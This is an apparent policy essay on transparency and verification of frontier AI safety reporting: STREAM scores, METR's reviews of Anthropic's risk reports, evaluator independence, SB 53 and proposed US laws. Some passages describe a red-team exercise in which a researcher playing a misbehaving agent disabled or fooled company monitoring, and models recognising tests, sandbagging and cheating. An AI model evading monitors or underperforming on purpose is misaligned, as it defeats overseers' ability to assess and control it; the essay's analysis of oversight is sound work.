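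In October 2025 Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, then all three resolved the differences and sent the results to the companies for comment. Their totals count 23 criteria rather than 28, probably because some of the 28 are alternatives. For instance, a test is graded either by humans or automatically, and it either has a human baseline or lacks one.

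The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly. The best-documented test for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. OpenAI's reporting on o3 varied by test. A test on laboratory protocols met 11 of 20 criteria, and one with long written answers on biological risk met 8 of 22.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one of the three reports, and eight of those were met fully. None of the reports met the other seven. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete statement of what would disprove a conclusion about the model's abilities.

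These scores are more than a year old, and the companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed, so the scores are a poor guide to how any of the three companies reports now. They probably overstate how well the industry as a whole reported at the time, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published a lot. The figure of 16 is the encouraging one, because it means a company could improve by copying its rivals. For example, Google gave margins of error for the virology test, and the other two gave human scores.

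Some recent reporting is better on particular points. OpenAI disclosed how many experimental results its Bio-Probe test uses and where they came from. But Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives no cut-off for CB-2, the same omission that Reed and colleagues found in 2025, although STREAM does not cover trials with human participants.

### Results that nobody else has reported

Readers can also judge a score by whether anyone else got the same one. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects public test results and marks what is missing from each. It fills in its evaluation cards automatically from existing sources, because forms that developers must complete by hand have never been widely adopted. By 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

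For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the maximum answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the outsider supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developer supplied none.

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had published the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Differences in set-up could explain many of these gaps without any cheating. Still, when only the developer's figure is available, someone else testing the model might have got a noticeably different one.

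Most of this evidence concerns ordinary capability benchmarks, so it bears only indirectly on tests for weapons or deception, many of which are private. An evaluation card also can't reveal tests that a developer ran but never mentioned, so someone has to look inside the company to find them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed the sections of Anthropic's two 2026 risk reports that deal with automated research. It wrote that it would probably have rejected the February report's conclusion if it had had only the evidence Anthropic presented. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but partly because of its own tests of the model. METR also reviewed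 Anthropic's planned changes to the report. Anthropic had revised an earlier report, on sabotage by the same model, within three weeks while METR (2026) was reviewing it.

The August report raised a more serious problem. Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research mattered because a doubling is the company's own threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the pace is compared with the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the change must be plausibly due to AI.

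METR also received a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

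In Anthropic's defence, 1.97 is less than 2, and the company suspected that its central estimate was too high. Sam McCandlish wrote in the company's public answer, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". That is probably true, but it supports METR's wording better than Anthropic's. If the company could not be that precise, it should have told the public about the same doubts it described to METR. In early November, days before the admission in its amended S-1, Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

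People who read only the public report in August could not have discovered any of this. They learned of it about three months later from an organisation that had seen both versions, and Anthropic still kept most of the key evidence redacted.

### Access, money and the right to publish

METR did not always have such access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal text. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers have to rely partly on the company's restraint.

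METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the published version but had no editorial control, according to METR (2026).

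In October, Anthropic went further and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

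In an earlier exercise with such access, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. Reassuringly, METR (2026) adds that an AI agent would have to plan the attack in writing, and that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Nobody could have learned any of this by testing the finished model from outside.

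Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough. Its example is the Hugging Face break-in, which such testing could not have caught because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to do embedded work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the example is hard to dispute.

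Governments also test models before release, through the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Taxpayers fund both, so neither depends on developers for money. In 2024 the two bodies published joint reports on their tests of OpenAI's o1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In other cases, such as Claude Fable 5.2, an institute's results appear in the developer's system card, which the developer edits. Developers' co-operation has been largely voluntary, so Anthropic could decline a British test in September.

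Private evaluators are harder to keep financially independent. Anthropic holds that an evaluator should own no equity in the company it examines and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet in September it chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and agreed to fund the work itself. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Faculty, the Accenture business in charge, had already worked with Anthropic on one of the biology tests in the Claude 4 report.

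Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but did not yet exist. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture still has a conflict of interest, because it could lose both a client and a supplier by publishing a damaging review.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it still isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's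 access at any time.

Gyges wrote this in September. Two months later, METR used its access to criticise Anthropic's public statements in a review, which is fair evidence against the charge of closeness. The objection about access still stands, because Anthropic could end METR's access after a bad report, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

Access is also of little use if a company makes no testable claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that discussion of auditing is more advanced than the science, because companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around such claims and making the results public.

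Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes some way towards letting outsiders check its conclusions. Its misalignment section sets out an argument in eight numbered claims, which outsiders can challenge separately. But several of these claims are that something is "unlikely" or "somewhat likely", and an evaluator could study the evidence for months without being able to refute a claim that something is "somewhat likely".

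### Models that recognise a test

Even an evaluator with full access can be misled if the model recognises that it is being tested. The model might then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately perform badly to hide an ability. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Newer models recognised the company's re-creation of the Mythos 5 break-in as a simulation.

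Testers can look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's written reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI review the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately. The same review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

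Both safeguards depend on the developer, which must provide the reasoning and answer the checklist truthfully. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable suggests that the reasoning may also be becoming a worse guide. Good results on alignment tests can mislead too because, as Cotra notes, training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

Records of ordinary use are a useful supplement because a routine coding job looks less like a test to a model. Few outsiders can see these records without the kind of access METR now has at Anthropic. STREAM does little to help readers check whether a model recognised a test. Its first version has no separate criterion for this, so a developer could meet every item on the list without answering that question.

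### What employees know

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thought fairly well of Anthropic's August report, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Employees are best placed to know whether that presumption is right, and SB 53 gives some of them legal protection if they speak up.

Under the Act, a frontier developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues with the power to investigate, or punish the employee for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send anyone who uses it monthly updates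 on the investigation.

The weakness is that "covered employee" means only someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This leaves out contractors and most engineers, salespeople and managers, any of whom might come across a problem. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an engineer on the product team might know exactly which safeguards were running at launch and still not be covered.

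The best reply is that California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protects employees in any job who tell the government or a superior about what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework or mislead the public about catastrophic risk, so the general law would probably protect an engineer who reported either. SB 53's special rules can then focus on the people most likely to see a danger early.

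This reply covers lawbreaking but not conduct that is dangerous and legal. SB 53 lets a company choose its own tests, so a company that picked an easy one and described it honestly might not have broken any law. A safety employee who thought the result hid a catastrophic danger could report it under SB 53, but the engineer could not rely on either law. Neither law protects anyone who takes a concern to a newspaper.

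Neither clearly covers a conversation with an outside evaluator. Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to speak directly to its staff, and many employees would more naturally confide in an embedded METR researcher than in the attorney general. But the researcher is not among the recipients SB 53 lists, so an employee who confided in one would be relying mainly on the company's goodwill.

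## What a lasting practice would require

Medicine has tried for more than twenty years to make companies and universities publish test results they would rather keep private. The sponsor of a clinical trial sees the results before anyone else, much as an AI developer does with its own safety tests. Some sponsors abused that advantage. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit in 2004 for suppressing results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children.

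### What made researchers register and report trials

From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish a trial unless its sponsor had entered it in a public register before enrolling patients. In 2007 Congress went further and required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, normally within a year of collecting the main data.

The journals' rule worked quickly. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714 in those five months. The journals had no legal powers, but they could refuse to publish researchers' work, and researchers need publications to advance their careers.

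The law requiring sponsors to report trial results worked less well. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and for 64% overall, and compliance had not improved since July 2018. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine offenders $10,000 a day or more but had not fined anyone. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, the FDA could not enforce the requirement until it issued a further rule in 2016, nine years after the law passed.

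Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. This suggests that much of the failure came from neglect at institutions where nobody was in charge of reporting, rather than from deliberate concealment.

The World Health Organization's 2015 call for sponsors to publish the results of all clinical trials achieved very little without a law or a gatekeeper to enforce it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 the universities had 1,468 overdue trials without results on the American register. By the study's count, US law covered only four of them. That is an undercount, because a court had extended the law to older trials earlier that year, but the law did not cover most of the universities' trials.

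Even the journals' rule had limits. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and posted summary results for 46%. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, welcomed the World Health Organization's statement but argued that it needed to be accompanied by audits, better data and accountability for individuals. Researchers have since built public dashboards that show how each institution performs, such as the one described in *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers*.

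### Where the comparison with AI fails

No AI developer depends on a gatekeeper the way a researcher depends on journals, though job applicants may come closest to filling that role. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then became much more interested in the practice. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that applicants may cite a practice merely to show that they would fit in, which would mislead the other company about how much the practice matters.

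Safety reports for AI models also need to come out sooner than drug trial results. A year is a reasonable time to report a drug trial, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A safety report published a year after release would describe a model that few people still used.

AI should be much easier to supervise than clinical trials in terms of the number of organizations involved. ClinicalTrials.gov held 118,602 trials from more than 9,000 sources by the start of 2012, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* (Kirillova, 2012). There are perhaps five or ten frontier AI developers, few enough for one official to contact them all directly.

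Medicine's register of trials is the most useful thing it has that AI lacks. Sponsors register a trial before they know how it will turn out, so anyone can later see if its results are missing. DeVito and colleagues could calculate a compliance rate only because they had a list of trials to start from.

### A fixed minimum content

A developer should have to answer the same core questions about every model the rules cover. These would include which dangers it tested for, which version it tested, how the model performed with its safeguards on and off, and what result would have changed the decision to release. The regulator would maintain the list and revise it regularly. It could build on the STREAM checklist, which already covers biology and chemistry.

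Medicine's experience suggests adding a register of tests. A developer would enter each dangerous-capability test before running it and could not remove the entry. Readers could then tell when a developer had published only its best results, as Milgrom's theory of disclosure requires. If the entries would reveal too much, the developer could file them confidentially and publish only the number of entries.

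A fixed list risks becoming obsolete. Ziosi and colleagues, in their November report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to implement SB 53, call this an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed. They count the level of detail in companies' safety frameworks among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

A list of questions should stay useful longer than a list of tests. A biology benchmark from 2024 may already be useless, but the question "what score would have made you hold the model back?" is still worth asking.

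### A trigger that the firm does not control

SB 53 covers models above a computation threshold, but outsiders usually can't check whether a model is above it. Ziosi and colleagues think California should also settle early which models the law covers.

Revenue is easier to verify. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from the summer of 2026, would have covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A revenue test alone would miss a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell yet, or a company that gives its models away.

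A public register could help show which models the reporting duty covers. Every developer above a modest size would list each general-purpose model that it releases or that its staff use widely, and state whether the duty applies and why. The regulator could demand evidence, including computation figures, and overrule the developer. Leaving a model off the register would be a violation that anyone could spot.

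Companies would correctly complain that such a rule covers many harmless models, but an entry for a harmless model would take a few minutes, and only dangerous models would need a full report. Models that a company uses only internally are harder to police, so this part of the register would depend on inspections and whistleblowers.

### Full versions for government, marked gaps for the public

European regulators receive full reports that the public rarely sees, while SB 53 gives the public summaries that can omit facts without marking the omission. Under a better rule, the developer would send the government a complete report and publish the same document with each removal marked in place, along with its approximate length and the reason for it. Officials would compare the two versions and could order the developer to restore a passage.

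In its assessment of Anthropic, METR included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. This shows that an outside assessor can tell readers where evidence has been left out without revealing that evidence.

One objection is that a complete account of how a model helps with biological weapons would be worth stealing, and governments get hacked too. Officials could read the most dangerous details on the company's premises and take nothing away. It is harder to guard against a government that wants the public to know less than the company would have disclosed. That is a reason to let an official outside the security services decide on redactions, and to publish the number the government requested.

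### Independent review

Several critics think SB 53 does too little to verify compliance. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions", not verified compliance. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement has to rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups asked Congress to require independent audits.

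Ziosi and colleagues are more favourable to the law but agree that California must strengthen its means of verification. The law follows the "trust but verify" approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. So far, California has done less to enact the government checks than the company-led practices and disclosure.

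Developers would need to give reviewers access to records, staff and unreleased models. A regulator should decide who counts as independent and preferably assign the reviewer, because companies that choose their own can look for a lenient one. Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026 included rules to prevent companies from doing this, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

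The White House has moved faster than Congress on external safety audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The word "hire" suggests that the companies will choose their own auditors.

Many people doubt that there are enough competent reviewers, and the short deadline will test whether there are. The regulator could do the reviews itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. This seems right for now, though relying on one agency would give its mistakes a great deal of influence.

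### Penalties that someone imposes

The FDA's record suggests that fines have little effect if regulators don't impose them. The size of the fine matters too. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. If the company thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of paying, the expected fine is about five minutes' revenue.

A daily fine suits a missing report better than a one-time fine because it grows until the developer publishes. The regulator could list every overdue report on a public website, notify the developer, and start charging automatically after a fixed period. A small automatic penalty may well deter more than a huge one that officials hesitate to use. The developer would name an executive to sign each report and answer for it, which is close to Goldacre's individual accountability.

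Heavier penalties could also make companies more guarded about what they publish. California's attorney general has already used OpenAI's own publications against it, and other developers will have noticed. The law can limit this effect by penalising missing or false reports but never a bad result, and by treating companies leniently if they correct errors promptly. It can't remove it entirely, since an honest report of a dangerous accident may still help the victims sue.

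### Regulators who can read what they receive

If five developers each sent the government a 200-page report every month, it would receive 12,000 pages a year. An official who studied 20 pages a day for 220 working days would get through 4,400, so three people could read everything. Checking the claims would take many more people, because they would have to rerun the tests and question the engineers.

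A strict rule can become a formality if there aren't enough staff to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it lacked the capacity to meet its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

California faces the same problem with accidents. Ziosi and colleagues want the state to decide early how it will pick out the incident reports that need urgent attention. They also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents.

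The salaries of a few dozen specialists are tiny compared with what developers spend, although cost is the usual objection. Recruiting the specialists is harder. The Carnegie report illustrates the difficulty, because several of its contributors have since changed jobs. Michael Chen, one of its thirteen authors, is now at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another author, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI.

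The report discloses these moves and states that the contributors finished their work on it before they changed jobs. The moves don't invalidate the report's advice, but a policy of trusting companies to design their own safety practices also suits the companies. The moves are good evidence that regulators and developers recruit from the same small group of people, and developers can usually pay more.

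### What the current proposals would change

Four proposals for American law were under discussion in early December 2026. One is an outline by Amodei, the head of a developer. The other three, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, are bills or drafts from members of Congress, and none has passed. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

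The UK has proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which it hopes to pursue when it presides over the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

| Proposal | Reporting | Who would check | Main government powers |
|---|---|---|---|
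| Amodei's plan | Mandatory risk assessments | Outside testers and auditors, and evaluators embedded in companies | Block risky training; impose a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next |
| FRONTIER Act | The July version required model cards, risk-management frameworks and incident reports | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
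| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before release | Independent verification organisations | License advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards, block releases, limit the growth of capabilities, impose civil penalties |
| Manchester Compact | Disclosure of risks and incidents | Independent checks, in a form still to be agreed | None specified |

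The proposals agree most on independent review, which all of them include. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because its evaluators would work for the government and test models before internal use as well as before release. It would therefore cover a model like OpenAI's prototype in the Hugging Face case. Its main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

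The bills do less to guarantee that the public learns anything. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would have to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. Licensing could make public reports seem redundant, much as Europe's confidential reports might. Medicine avoided this problem by requiring public results as well as official approval. The June proposals in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* are clearer about public reporting than the descriptions of the bills, and would require developers to publish test summaries, safety frameworks, system cards and regular risk reports.

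Opinion on federal preemption has shifted considerably in a few months. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, was narrower. It would have overridden only new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor, and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm.

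States can therefore keep experimenting, as California is already doing. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November the state proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories.

The Manchester Compact is the vaguest of the five proposals, but the only one that might include Chinese developers, since China belongs to the G20. An agreement on principles would probably resemble the Seoul commitments of 2024, which led many companies to publish frameworks but not to report on every release. Britain has no AI law of its own to give the principles force, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first.

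### The case against heavier duties

Every requirement costs money, and most of that cost is the same whatever the company's size. Suppose an annual audit, with the staff to support it, costs $5 million. That is 0.01% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, 1% at $500 million, and 10% at $50 million. The usual solution is to place more duties on larger companies. The original FRONTIER Act had such tiers, and one of its sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin, stressed that it targeted only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But tiers let a small company release a dangerous model with little scrutiny, so a small developer whose model does badly on a government test should lose its exemption.

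Developers that release their models' weights can't watch how people use the copies, so they can't report most incidents. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If it made no exception for copies that others had modified, it could end open releases by any company with assets to lose. Amodei's principle that courts should apportion responsibility by fault would be fairer. But developers of open models can still test them before release, and this testing matters more for an open model because the developer can't withdraw it.

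Another worry is that lawyers will write the reports. If a misleading sentence can lead to a fine, a cautious company will prefer sentences too vague to be false, and it will cut candid remarks like those that made OpenAI's account of Astra's monitorability informative. This is probably the most serious objection to penalties, and a longer list of mandatory topics would make the problem worse. The solution in medicine is to ask for numbers in a standard table, which leave less room for careful wording. Companies could still add prose, with some protection for good-faith statements, as SB 53 already provides for statements about catastrophic risk.

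The last charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Axios reports that David Sacks used the phrase to describe Amodei's November plan. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was received coldly outside Anthropic. Amodei has acknowledged such accusations before, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

Sacks's version of the charge, that heavy rules favour the richest laboratories, is weak against rules that apply only to the largest developers. The version that deserves more attention is that a company may support a weak law to prevent a strong one. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might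 make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Amodei's November outline, which includes government power to block risky training, appeared six weeks after the leak. Anthropic may have changed its mind, responded to the criticism, or asked for more in an essay than it expected to get in a bill.

Lawmakers can rely less on any one company's draft by getting their facts elsewhere, which again depends on staff. An agency with people who can rerun a biology test doesn't have to ask Anthropic whether a proposed rule is workable.
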